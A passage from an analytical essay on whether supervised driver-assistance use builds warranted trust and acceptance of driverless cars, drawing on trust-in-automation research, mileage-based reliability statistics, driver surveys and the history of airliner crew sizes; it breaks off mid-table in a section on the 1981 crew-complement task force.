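After a good year with a Level 2 car, an owner may reasonably trust it on her usual motorway. Concluding that the car could drive without her supervision goes much further. The second premise of the on-ramp hypothesis is that supervised use leads people to expect more of automation than their experience supports. To test this premise, we need to know how trust forms and how much trust a record of use can justify.

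### What trust rests on

In the 1980s the psychologist Bonnie Muir proposed that people come to trust machines much as they come to trust each other. They first find the other's behavior predictable, then regard the other as dependable, and finally have faith, a general judgement that goes beyond what they have seen. Muir and Neville Moray tested this on a simulated process plant in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) and found that faith mattered early and predictability came last. Operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was.

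Lee and See explain the reversed order by dropping the idea that trust develops in stages. In their account, trust can rest on how the automation has performed, how it works, or what its designers built it to do, and people use whatever information they have. Muir and Moray's operators had read a description of the automation before they saw it run, so they started with its purpose. Similarly, a car buyer hears the product's name and the salesman's account before she drives the car.

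This makes the second premise harder to prove than it looks. Ten flights are far too few to show an airline passenger that flying is safe, but her trust is still warranted because she also knows something about pilot training and accident statistics. A driver may also have good evidence about her car from outside her own experience. Her trust is excessive only if it goes beyond what all her evidence supports.

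Lee and See call trust that exceeds the automation's abilities "overtrust" and trust that falls short of them "distrust". They add that trust can be right on average but wrong in particular cases. A driver might correctly think that her car handles most situations, but trust it equally on a straight road and at an exit with faded markings. Her trust lacks what they call "specificity", so she won't know when to watch most closely.

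### How trust falls after failures and recovers

Much of what psychologists know about trust after failures comes from a simulated pasteurisation plant, whose operators could use three automatic controllers or do the work by hand. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that the effect of a fault on trust was spread over several trials. Lee and See describe the pattern with a first-order equation, which in its simplest form is:

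change in trust per trial = k × (S − T)

T is the operator's present trust, S is the level of trust that the machine's current behavior would eventually produce, and k sets how fast trust moves from T towards S. Suppose trust is 80 out of 100, a permanent fault would eventually lower it to 40, and k is one half. Trust then falls to 60, 50 and 45 over the next three trials, with the largest drop first.

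Trust may not recover fully after a repair, although by the equation alone it would recover as quickly as it fell. Lee and See suggest that operators who have switched to manual control can't see that the automation is working again. Trust also depends more on the machine's worst behavior than on its typical behavior, and a small unpredictable fault can damage trust more than a large constant one. Operators can learn to work around a constant fault, and they will keep relying on faulty automation if they already know about the fault.

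In the plant, reliance also depended on self-confidence. Operators tended to choose manual control when they had little trust in the automation and were confident in their own skill, and automatic control when the reverse was true. Lee's model of these two attitudes, together with each operator's individual bias, accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use of the controllers. So a driver who has lost confidence in her driving might rely more on her car's automation without trusting it more.

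Two of the plant findings are especially relevant to the on-ramp hypothesis, but they have different implications for it. A fault in one controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently, so people can be quite specific about what they trust. But operators also checked distrusted controllers more often than trusted ones. Lee and See infer that trust in a well-regarded machine may continue to grow even when the machine sometimes fails, as trust did among the participants who missed the failures in Sibley and colleagues' experiment.

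A trusting temperament does not seem to be why people miss automation failures. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which the automation's reliability was constant. People who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Perhaps trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

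The evidence from the plant studies is also weaker than their influence suggests. FORRT's replication database lists a 2021 attempt to replicate Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* as failed because the new data did not follow the original patterns.

### What 12,000 clean miles can prove

A driver's chance of covering n miles without a failure is (1 − p)^n, by the same rule as for clean trips, with p now the failure rate per mile. When p is small, this is very close to e^(−pn) (here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718). To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible, we set that chance to 5%:

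e^(−pn) = 0.05

pn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

p ≈ 3 / n

If a driver's car has gone 12,000 miles without a failure, roughly a year of driving for an American, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/12,000, or one failure in 4,000 miles. If the car failed more often than that, she would have had less than a 5% chance of a year without a failure. The car may be a thousand times more reliable, but 12,000 miles is too few to establish that.

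Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a car that matched human drivers would have a reliability R of 1 − 0.0000000109 per mile. For a confidence level C of 95%, the number of miles it must drive without a death is:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) = −2.996 / −0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

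A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The calculation assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same hundred cars.

Less serious accidents happen more often, so they require fewer miles. The table uses the human rates that Kalra and Paddock give.

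| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed | Years at 12,000 miles a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 22,900 |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 324 |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 131 |
| All crashes, including an estimate of unreported ones | 382 | 784,000 | 65 |

A person would have to drive the same car with the same software from age 18 to 83, without even a minor, unreported collision, to have just enough evidence that the car crashes no more often than an average driver.

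That last condition matters even within a single year. If the carmaker changes the software substantially four times and she drives 2,400 miles with each of the five versions, her record with the current one rules out only failure rates worse than one in 800 miles. She can count the earlier miles too if the new version is at least as good as the old ones, but she has to trust that it is. The bound also applies only to the kinds of road and weather she has driven in.

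Carmakers can largely solve the problem of too few miles by pooling the records of many owners, as Tesla does in its published safety figures, but drivers were still supervising the automation during those miles.

### Why a supervised record says little about unsupervised safety

An accident under supervision usually requires two failures: the car makes a critical error and the supervisor fails to correct it. A simple model multiplies them:

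accident rate = e × m

Below, e is the rate of critical errors, meaning errors that would cause an accident if nobody stepped in, and m is the share of them that the supervisor misses. All the figures in the next table are invented.

| | Critical errors (e) | Share missed (m) | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First car, attentive supervisor | 1 in 10,000 miles | 5% | 1 in 200,000 miles |
| First car, no supervisor | 1 in 10,000 miles | 100% | 1 in 10,000 miles |
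| Improved car, inattentive supervisor | 1 in 100,000 miles | 50% | 1 in 200,000 miles |
| Improved car, no supervisor | 1 in 100,000 miles | 100% | 1 in 100,000 miles |

The improved car makes a tenth as many critical errors as the original, but its supervisor misses ten times as large a share of them, so the two cars have identical accident records under supervision. Those records alone therefore don't show that removing the supervisor would multiply accidents by 20 in the original car but only double them in the improved one.

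However, inattention can offset only a limited amount of improvement, because a supervisor can miss at most 100% of the car's errors. If she misses 5% at first, cutting the error rate e by more than a factor of 20 makes the car safer even if she falls asleep. The danger is greatest at intermediate error rates, when the car is reliable enough that she stops paying attention but still needs her supervision.

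She could learn little from her own experience about how reliable her car is. About 94% of owners who attentively supervised the first car would drive 12,000 miles in a year without an accident. About 30% would see no critical errors at all and would feel they had proof that the car doesn't need them, even though it would crash on average once every 10,000 miles on its own.

An ordinary owner can't reliably estimate e from her own interventions, because she can't check what the car would have done without them. If she brakes early, she never learns whether the car was about to brake too. She may count a needless takeover as a failure of the car, or dismiss a necessary one because nothing happened. By contrast, Kalra and Paddock note that developers almost always test with trained operators, and can analyse each incident afterwards to work out what the car would have done if the operator had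 not stepped in.

The model leaves out some factors that favour removing the supervisor. Supervisors can cause accidents as well as prevent them, as in the 111 Autopilot crashes in which drivers accidentally cancelled the steering. A company that builds a car to run without a supervisor may also lower e by adding better sensors or a way to stop safely. But an owner who sleeps in her Level 2 car changes only m, because the car itself stays the same.

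### How drivers' trust changes with use

The best direct test of whether experience corrects trust is *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars* (Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues, 2018), which studied 106 employees of the Dutch infrastructure ministry who had never been in a Level 2 car. Each drove for about 20 minutes on a motorway, an urban road and a rural road in the Netherlands, and also rode as a passenger, using two of the study's Tesla, Mercedes and Volvo models. They rated how much they trusted such a car to handle 12 situations without them, from 1 (no trust) to 5 (full trust), before the session, just after it and two weeks later.

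| Situation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping distance and staying in lane on a highway | 4.21 | 4.62 | 4.43 |
| The vehicle in front brakes hard | 3.49 | 4.04 | 3.87 |
| A curve on the highway | 3.63 | 2.81 | 2.52 |
| The driver's lane ends | 2.93 | 2.23 | 2.24 |
| A deer crosses the highway | 2.69 | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Heavy rain | 2.96 | 2.57 | 2.71 |
| Driving at night | 3.61 | 3.28 | 3.26 |

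Trust rose in the first two situations, which all the cars could handle, and fell in the other five. Most participants had felt the car stray from its lane in a tight curve, and trust in curves fell most. None of the cars could merge by itself when its lane ended. Walker and colleagues conclude that experience improved calibration. The ratings support this conclusion, because trust should have risen in all seven situations if 20 minutes in the car had simply made people more comfortable.

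Nobody met a deer during the drives, so people can't have learned about deer from experience alone. A presentation had introduced them to partial automation, and an expert in the passenger seat explained what the car could do. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the presentation, the expert and the driving. They also didn't measure how well the cars performed at night, so the lower rating for night driving could reflect general caution as much as better calibration.

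The ratings stayed fairly stable for two weeks, although those for heavy rain and ordinary lane-keeping no longer differed significantly from the ratings before the drive. This is encouraging for dealers who want to teach buyers about a car's limits, but it doesn't show how the ratings would change after six months of driving without a lane-keeping failure or a hazard such as a deer.

Trust can also rise because people learn a system's limits. In a simulator study by Gold and colleagues, summarised by Walker and colleagues, a Level 3 car prompted drivers to take over three times in about 20 minutes, with seven seconds' warning each time. Afterwards, drivers saw less of a safety advantage in the system but trusted it more. The researchers had told them that they would sometimes need to take over, and the car had warned them each time, as promised. The warnings may have warranted their trust,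 provided drivers did not assume that every failure would come with one.

Studies of adaptive cruise control suggest that what drivers trust matters as much as how much they trust it. In a simulator study by Rajaonah and colleagues, drivers used the system until a truck cut in ahead. Some braked only once the truck was in their lane. Those who braked earlier reported high trust in the way they and the system worked together, but not in the system itself. A survey by Dickie and Boyle found that drivers who did not know how cruise control worked tended to overestimate it. Careful and overconfident drivers could therefore get the same score on a questionnaire whose only question is "Do you trust the system?"

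For longer-term use, we have to rely on interviews. For *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) interviewed 17 people who had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving for at least six months, most of them for 90% or more of their driving. Their trust grew gradually as the car drove well, and some described moments when they thought it had saved them. One said it had "swerved right out of the way" of a car running a red light. The same owner described driving through a storm with almost no view through the windshield, and credited the car with seeing everything.

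When an automated car swerves to avoid a collision, that is real evidence for trusting it, but owners can easily give it too much weight. The driver doesn't know whether she would have avoided the other car herself. A good swerve also doesn't show that the car makes few critical errors, since a system could react faster than a person to red-light runners and still misread a lane closure.

Surprises reduced trust. One owner said that his car took a familiar intersection the same way 98 times out of 100 and then unexpectedly did something different, so he never fully trusted it. Another described having to "restart each trust again" after every software update, which is reasonable because each new version has only a short record. Several owners used the system only where they expected it to do well, such as on highways. That is good calibration, but it means that their record with the system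 comes from the easiest roads.

Their doubts did not always keep them attentive. One owner admitted to falling asleep for a few seconds on the highway, and another said that during long use "you could zone out". A third felt nervous when he returned to manual driving. That nervousness could make him rely more on the car regardless of how much he trusted it, as with the plant operators who lacked confidence in their own skill.

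These accounts fit the second premise poorly, because most of the interviewees seemed well aware that the car could fail. But Mukherjee and colleagues recruited them partly through social media and referrals, and interviewed only current users. This excluded people who had lost trust and given up the system, as well as anyone who had stopped driving after overtrust led to a serious crash. The interviews also date from 2024, when the software made more mistakes for drivers to notice.

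### When experience inflates trust

Drivers learn from experience how far to trust automation when its errors are frequent enough for one driver to encounter and obvious enough to notice. The Dutch drivers felt the car drift in a curve within 20 minutes. If the car makes an error on 2% of passes through the intersection, an owner has a 13% chance of seeing nothing wrong in 100 passes. If a software update reduces the error rate to 0.1%, that chance rises to 90%, and most owners no longer see the errors that kept them wary.

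Much of that extra trust would be warranted, because the car has improved. But one driver's experience is too limited to show whether the car is safe enough to drive unsupervised. Suppose again that a car makes one critical error in 100,000 miles. About 89% of owners would drive 12,000 miles without encountering one. Yet if each error caused a crash, the unsupervised car would crash about five times as often as human drivers, who crash about once in 526,000 miles according to the reported figures. Most owners would never have had to intervene, but they would be wrong to conclude that they never will.

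Small mistakes may keep drivers from trusting automation too much. Autopilot's frequent early errors, for example, may have kept the drivers in Fridman's study vigilant. This works only if drivers treat small mistakes as signs of larger ones, and the effect weakens as engineers fix the small ones. Because passengers notice smoothness, a carmaker could fix small mistakes faster than critical ones, and trust would then rise faster than safety.

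None of this shows how many owners overtrust their cars. A rating of 4 out of 5 can't show whether an owner overtrusts the car, because nobody knows what rating a car with one critical error in 100,000 miles deserves. Researchers could instead ask owners, when they buy the car and again a year later, how far they think it would drive without them before it crashed. Because the answers would be in miles, researchers could compare them with an estimate of e from the carmaker's logs.

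## Whether trust in driver assistance carries over to driverless cars

People can trust their Level 2 cars far more than they should and still refuse to ride in a driverless taxi. But the third premise of the on-ramp hypothesis is that the trust people gain while supervising automation makes them more willing to accept automation that nobody supervises.

People in the United States grew less comfortable with driverless cars as Level 2 cars spread. If trust in driver assistance carries over to driverless cars, their comfort should have increased, other things being equal.

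### What American drivers said from 2019 to 2025

The most detailed figures come from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026). The foundation, a research charity founded by the American Automobile Association (AAA), surveyed about 2,000 drivers every summer for seven years, nearly 14,000 in all, using the same questions each time. Respondents first watched a video explaining the levels of automation. The analysis included only licensed drivers who said they understood at least some of the video.

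Drivers were asked how much they would trust a vehicle at each level of automation to avoid a crash. The share who trusted Level 2 strongly or somewhat rose significantly over the period, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. The fall was clear among men, and drivers with a bachelor's degree showed a similar pattern. Both groups were also more likely than other drivers to want highly automated cars.

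Drivers also became less comfortable with the idea of fully automated robotaxis, private cars, rental cars and buses, but more comfortable with fully automated subways and trains.

Drivers became less concerned about every Level 2 problem the survey covered, including overreliance, though 44% were still very or extremely concerned about overreliance in 2025. Most concerns about the higher levels showed no significant trend. In 2025, 47% of drivers were very or extremely concerned that a Level 2 system might malfunction, compared with 81% for Level 5.

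These drivers could evidently trust one kind of automation more and another kind less. Lee's plant operators similarly lost trust in a faulty controller but not in others like it. So a gain in trust in driver assistance doesn't automatically carry over to driverless cars.

But the foundation recorded opinions and preferences, and did not compare people who had driven Level 2 cars with people who had only watched the video. The effect of personal experience is also hard to detect in national trends. Suppose the share of drivers who had used a Level 2 system rose by 20 percentage points in those years, and that using one made a person 15 percentage points more likely to accept a robotaxi. National acceptance would then rise by only 0.20 × 15 = 3 points, which a few negative news stories could offset.

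The AAA Foundation suggests that coverage of robotaxis driving past stopped school buses and through police scenes raised doubts about safety. Opinion had already shifted quickly in AAA's yearly poll. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reports that the share of drivers too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle rose from 63% to 73%. AAA's *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) reports that the share was still 71% a year after several widely reported incidents. Experience with driver assistance accumulates too slowly to explain a ten-point rise between one poll and the next.

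The market research company J.D. Power scores Americans' readiness for self-driving vehicles out of 100, and this score has also changed little since 2021. *Stakes are High and Consumer Confidence is Fragile for Automated Vehicles* (2023) reports that it fell to 37 in 2023, five points below its 2021 level. *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports that it was 39 in both 2024 and April 2026, even though the share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58% between those two surveys.

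Since then, Broderick (2026) reported in October, in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, that Americans may be warming to robotaxis. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that the public's impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 while more people considered using it. People can apparently become more willing to use a robotaxi service without thinking better of the company, perhaps because the service has become available or convenient.

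### Why people at the extremes drift to the middle

The AAA Foundation's yearly samples mostly contain different people, but 316 drivers answered in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. Each time, they said which level they would be most comfortable owning if cost were no barrier. The foundation published the results as percentages, which convert into these numbers of people:

| Level first preferred | People at first | Moved down | Stayed | Moved up | People choosing it later |
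|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | – | 17 | 16 | 38 |
| 1 | 30 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 33 |
| 2 | 76 | 15 | 40 | 21 | 100 |
| 3 | 70 | 29 | 25 | 16 | 65 |
| 4 | 58 | 33 | 19 | 6 | 39 |
| 5 | 49 | 28 | 21 | – | 41 |

Of the 107 drivers who first preferred Level 4 or 5, 61 (57%) later chose a lower level. Much of this decline could reflect regression to the mean rather than disillusionment, because extreme first answers tend to be followed by more moderate ones even when nobody has changed their mind. Someone who wavers between Levels 3 and 5, and happens to say 5 the first time, can only repeat that answer or move down. Answers at the bottom of the scale would tend to rise for the same reason, and 16 of the 33 people who began at Level 0 did move up.

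The share of the 316 people who preferred Level 4 or 5 fell from 34% to 25%. Fifty-four people moved from those levels to a lower one, and 27 moved the other way. If both moves had been equally likely, a split this uneven would occur in about one in 250 surveys. Regression to the mean can't be the whole explanation, because wavering alone should move roughly as many people into each group as out of it.

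Still, the decline may have little to do with experience with automation. These 316 drivers were about five years older the second time, and drivers over 60 tend to prefer Level 2. They were also not a representative sample, and the full yearly samples showed no significant trend in preference for Level 4 or Level 5.

More of the people who began at Level 2 moved up, to levels that need no constant supervision, than moved down (27.6% against 19.7%). This fits the hypothesis, but chance could explain it, because there are three levels above Level 2 and only two below. If the 36 people who switched had picked at random among the other five levels, about 22 would have moved up and 14 down, close to the actual 21 and 15. We also don't know how many of these people had driven a Level 2 car and how many just liked the idea.

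### Owners and non-owners

Comparing people who have driver assistance with people who don't should give us more evidence about the effect of experience. AAA's *Three-Quarters of Americans “Afraid” to Ride in a Self-Driving Vehicle* (2016) found that owners of cars with features such as adaptive cruise control were on average 75% more likely to trust the technology. AAA concluded that gradual experience could ease people's fears and called these features "the building blocks towards self-driving cars". This was an early version of the on-ramp idea, though AAA saw the effect as something to hope for.

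AAA repeated the comparison in 2019 and got a similar figure. Owners were about 68% more likely to trust "these features" (lane keeping, adaptive cruise control, automatic emergency braking and self-parking). This figure concerns trust in features that owners already had, which is closer to the second premise than the third. The radio network Michigan Public (2019) reported instead that people with such experience were 70% more likely to be willing to ride in a fully self-driving car, which would have directly supported the third premise.

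Even if owners are more willing to ride in driverless cars, ownership may not be the reason, since enthusiasts for new technology may favour both. Suppose that a fifth of 1,000 people are enthusiasts, and that driver assistance has no effect on anyone's opinion:

| | Number | Own driver assistance | Would ride driverless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 200 | 60% | 70% |
| Everyone else | 800 | 20% | 20% |

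This gives 280 owners, 120 of them enthusiasts. Of the owners, 116 (41%) would ride in a driverless car, compared with 184 (26%) of the 720 non-owners. Owners are therefore about 60% more likely to accept a driverless car, even though owning driver assistance changed nobody's mind. A researcher who saw only these two percentages might well conclude that experience with driver assistance builds acceptance.

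Tesla owners are a particularly difficult group to learn from because someone who buys a product called Full Self-Driving has probably thought about driverless cars, and may have hoped to own one, before using the product. The long-term users whom Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed can explain how their trust grew, but there is no way to know what they would have thought of robotaxis if they had spent six months driving an ordinary car instead.

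Researchers can reduce this problem by asking about enthusiasm for technology and comparing owners and non-owners who are equally keen. This helps only to the extent that the questionnaire captures why people bought the system. In its 2026 release, J.D. Power calls lower-level automation a "critical pathway" to wider acceptance, but the release gives no comparison of users and non-users to support this.

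A better comparison would use people who got the technology without choosing it. Most newer cars in the US have lane centring and adaptive cruise control, so many buyers now get both because they come with the car they wanted. If a manufacturer made these features standard in a new model year, researchers could compare people who bought the car just before the change with people who bought it just after. These two groups should be much more alike than Tesla owners and the general public.

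### What a first driverless ride does

Driverless taxis raise the same selection problem, since riders choose to ride. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 40% of those who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who hadn't (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Only one adult in twenty had taken such a ride, and people who dread the idea are unlikely to be among them.

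ITS Digest's *Most Consumers Have Positive Experience with Robotaxis* reports that in J.D. Power's robotaxi survey, confidence was 76% among people who had ridden in a robotaxi, 20% in the general population without that experience, and 34% among non-riders in cities where robotaxis operate. This last group had not chosen to ride, so their extra 14 points might come from seeing the cars behave well in traffic, or people in those cities may have been keener on technology to begin with. Living where robotaxis operate does not persuade everyone. In *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026), only 5% of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents had used a driverless ride service in the period the survey covered, and most were sceptical of its safety.

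Studies that question the same people before and after a ride avoid much of this difficulty. In *An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) took 30 people with no experience of automated vehicles on a ride of about 40 minutes in a commercial driverless taxi, covering about 15 kilometres of city streets in Guangzhou, China. Average trust rose by 0.74 points on a scale from 1 to 7 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.13). Willingness to use and pay for the service also rose by 0.69 points among men, but not significantly among women.

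Wang and colleagues also report that "driving-related experience", which covered having a licence, driving style and experience with driver assistance, had no detectable effect on trust or acceptance. This is only weak evidence against the third premise, because just the 20 participants with licences answered the questions about driver assistance and driving style. If ten of them had used driver assistance and ten had not, the difference between the groups would have had to be about 1.3 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is a very large effect, and a useful carry-over from driver assistance could easily be a quarter of that size.

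The taxis had no failures, and two experimenters rode with each participant, so passengers who rode alone, or whose taxi stopped in the middle of a junction, might have reacted differently. The study also had no comparison group that filled in the questionnaire twice without riding, and the participants were young, with an average age of 25.

A study in Germany found a larger rise in trust with a Level 3 car. In *Acceptance and Trust*, Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues (2023) had 30 people drive a Mercedes with Drive Pilot on a motorway near Darmstadt. The system worked only behind another vehicle and at speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour. Participants used it about five times each, for an average of 3.2 minutes at a time.

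| Rating from 1 to 7 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 4.84 | 6.12 |
| Mistrust | 2.55 | 2.03 |
| Intention to use | 5.60 | 6.03 |
| Perceived safety | 4.43 | 4.70 |
| Importance of the eyes for control | 6.23 | 5.23 |

All the changes except the one in perceived safety were statistically significant. Again there was no comparison group, and most participants already liked technology. Most regularly used ordinary cruise control but rarely used adaptive cruise control or lane-keeping assistance. They therefore did not need long practice at supervising a car to gain trust in one that needed no supervision.

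In the German study, the carryover was from Level 3 to Level 2, the opposite of the direction the hypothesis predicts. After using the Level 3 system, participants let go of the steering wheel while the car was in Level 2, until it warned them to take hold again. Schwindt-Drews and colleagues could not tell whether these drivers overestimated the Level 2 system or had lost track of which system was on. Five participants said in interviews that they worried about confusing the two.

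The researchers recommend that carmakers release automated driving early for use in narrow conditions and then widen those conditions, because early contact builds acceptance. This approach is also gradual, but it starts with a car that already needs no constant supervision. Together with the Guangzhou results, it raises the possibility that people come to accept driverless cars mainly by riding in them. In that case, robotaxi companies could gain public acceptance without relying on people's experience with supervised driving.

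### Drivers who want to stay involved

Many people say they would want to keep watching the road even when the car doesn't require it. *User Acceptance of AI in Transport*, by Nordhoff, Calvert and colleagues, reports a survey of 9,339 drivers in nine countries, including Brazil, China, Germany and the US, conducted by a market research company in February 2021. Respondents read that a Level 3 car would let them do anything except sleep but could ask them to take over at any time. 71% agreed that they would want to remain engaged so that they could respond, for instance by touching the wheel now and then. Only 26% agreed that they would not want to monitor the car while it was in control.

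Wanting to be ready was a sensible answer from the 71%, since they had been told that the car might need them, and it doesn't make them opponents of unsupervised automation. We also can't infer from it how they would feel about a Level 4 taxi, in which a passenger has nothing to take over. In J.D. Power's *Mobility Confidence Index Study* (2024), though, 86% of consumers wanted to be able to take control of a fully self-driving vehicle if needed, so the wish for control is not confined to Level 3.

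That wish may also weaken with use. Nine of the 30 German drivers thought they had to monitor the system and so felt unable to turn away from the driving, but they assumed they could do so once they got used to it. The group's rating of how important their eyes were for control fell by one point after one outing. Nordhoff and colleagues' respondents had no experience with such a car, so their answers are a better guide to what drivers want at first than to what they will want after using one.

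Nordhoff and colleagues also estimated how closely trust is related to acceptance, a link the third premise depends on. Their statistical model predicts drivers' intention to use a Level 3 car from several attitudes at once. When the other attitudes stay the same, a driver with one standard deviation more trust has a 0.245 standard deviation higher intention to use the car. The corresponding figures are 0.360 for expecting the car to be useful and 0.297 for social influence, such as the status and pride of owning one.

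The researchers call the effect of trust small, but in their model trust also has an indirect effect. People who trust the car more expect it to be more useful, which adds about 0.227 × 0.360 = 0.08. In total, intention to use the car rises by roughly a third of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of trust. If only half of a gain in trust in Level 2 carried over to a driverless car, the intention to use one would rise by about a sixth of the original gain, measured in standard deviations.

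This is only a rough illustration, because the survey took place at one time and can't show which attitude came first. People who already plan to buy an automated car may persuade themselves to trust it. But the German drivers' trust rose by 1.28 points, about three times as much as their intention to use the system, which rose by 0.43. Their intention was already high, so it had less room to rise.

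Acceptance also depends on what people would use the car for. In J.D. Power's 2026 survey, 54% expressed high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, and 31% to transport children. People can also expect driverless cars to become common without wanting one. Gizmodo reported that 31% of Americans in a Gallup poll expected driverless cars to be common within five years, up from 19% in 2018. Only 19% thought they were likely to own or lease one in the next 20 years. Someone who considers the technology inevitable may tolerate it on the road, which is a weaker form of acceptance than choosing to ride in it.

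### A trial that could settle the question

To find out whether supervised driving changes people's views of driverless cars, researchers would have to choose at random who does it. They could lend several hundred people the same model of car for six months, with the Level 2 system switched off in half of the cars. Everyone would answer questions about driverless cars at the start and the end. Both groups would hear news about robotaxis and have similar shares of enthusiasts, so any larger change in the Level 2 group would probably come from using the system.

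Suppose 25% of people would accept a driverless ride at the end without Level 2 experience, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 35% with it. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of people in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.2275) / 0.01 ≈ 325

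The trial would therefore need about 650 people. The largest study covered earlier that lent people cars had 120. Researchers could use fewer people if they measured willingness on a graded scale and adjusted for each person's first answer, but 30 would still be far too few.

Questionnaires alone would not be enough, since people often misjudge what they would do. At the end of the study, the researchers could offer each participant a choice between a free driverless taxi ride and a small sum of money. They should also include all participants in the results, even those who disliked the Level 2 system and stopped using it, because dropping them would bring back the selection problem that random assignment had removed.

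A rise in acceptance would support the third premise but would not show that the trust behind it was unwarranted. To test that, the researchers could give a random half of the Level 2 drivers accurate figures at the end on how often the system makes serious errors and how often drivers have to correct them. If acceptance then fell back, these drivers had probably been relying on a false impression. If it held steady, they may have judged the technology about right or accepted driverless cars for reasons unrelated to the error rate.

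Several studies come close to this design. In the month-long Volvo and Tesla loans, people drove cars they had not chosen to buy, but the researchers set out to measure attention and had no group driving without the system. Walker and colleagues questioned Dutch drivers before and after they used Level 2 cars, but the drives were short and the questions were about Level 2 cars, which are not designed to drive unsupervised.

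Schwindt-Drews and colleagues cite simulator research by Metz and others in which people used automated driving repeatedly. Acceptance rose with experience, and drivers who never encountered the system's limits soon overestimated it. This comes closest to the pattern the hypothesis predicts, although a simulator removes the danger that makes people hesitate before a real driverless ride. Researchers who lend out Level 2 cars in future could learn much more by giving some volunteers the same car with the system switched off, and asking all volunteers about driverless taxis at the start and end of the loan.

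## Why airliners still carry two pilots

People may come to accept unsupervised automation without getting it. The fourth premise of the on-ramp hypothesis is that their acceptance helps bring about the supervisor's removal, and airliners provide the longest test of this. Pilots have supervised autopilots for about a century, and few passengers object. According to FLYER, an Airbus A350 has taxied, taken off and landed itself while its two pilots held their hands just above the controls. Yet large airliners still carry at least two pilots.

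### How crews grew and then shrank

US cockpit crews grew before they shrank, according to an appendix to *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981). In 1931 most airliners had one pilot. Two became usual from 1933, and Pan American added flight engineers to its flying boats. After a series of accidents, the government ruled in 1948 that every airliner with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds must also carry a flight engineer.

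Long-haul crews also included radio operators and navigators. Voice radio replaced the operators' Morse code, and by the 1970s inertial navigation, which calculates an aircraft's position from its movements, was replacing navigators. In both cases equipment took over most of the specialist's job and the pilots did the rest. The pilots still supervised the aircraft, so we can learn little from these changes about removing supervisors.

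Flight engineers are a better test because they watched the engines and other systems. In 1965 the FAA dropped the weight rule and instead required manufacturers to show that the crew they proposed could handle the workload. The FAA certified the Douglas DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

Several airlines nevertheless flew the 737 with three people. A federal arbitration panel ruled for a three-person crew at United in 1970. Another arbitrator let Aloha use two in 1971 because it flew in good weather and light traffic. Pilots at Wien went on strike in 1977 when the company cut the third position, and they did not accept two-person crews until 1979. United kept three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

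The main US pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), gives a different account in *Aviation's Safeguard*. It says Boeing itself required three people on the first 737s, partly because of the union's policy. The FAA certified the aircraft for a crew of two, which suggests that the third seat came from labour agreements. Airlines with the same aircraft and automation used different crew sizes for over a decade, which is hard to explain by growing trust in the automation.

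### The 1981 task force

The dispute reached its peak after the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a larger DC-9, for two pilots in 1980. ALPA objected, and President Reagan gave three experts 120 days to review the decision and consider the coming Boeing 757 and 767. John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, led the group, which also included a NASA pilot and an Air Force general. They held ten days of hearings and watched crews on dozens of flights.

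ALPA and the flight engineers' union wanted three people in the cockpit. They argued that a third crew member relieves the pilots when they are busy, looks out for other aircraft and can help if a pilot collapses. They also said automated systems were less reliable than manufacturers claimed and often added to the workload. The manufacturers, the airlines and some other pilots' groups replied that two-person crews had a good safety record, and that a third person with little to do would get bored and distract the others.

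McLucas and colleagues found mistakes or questionable choices in studies from both sides, so they did their own analysis of 230 accidents involving US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. They counted 74 as crew-related, meaning investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
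| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
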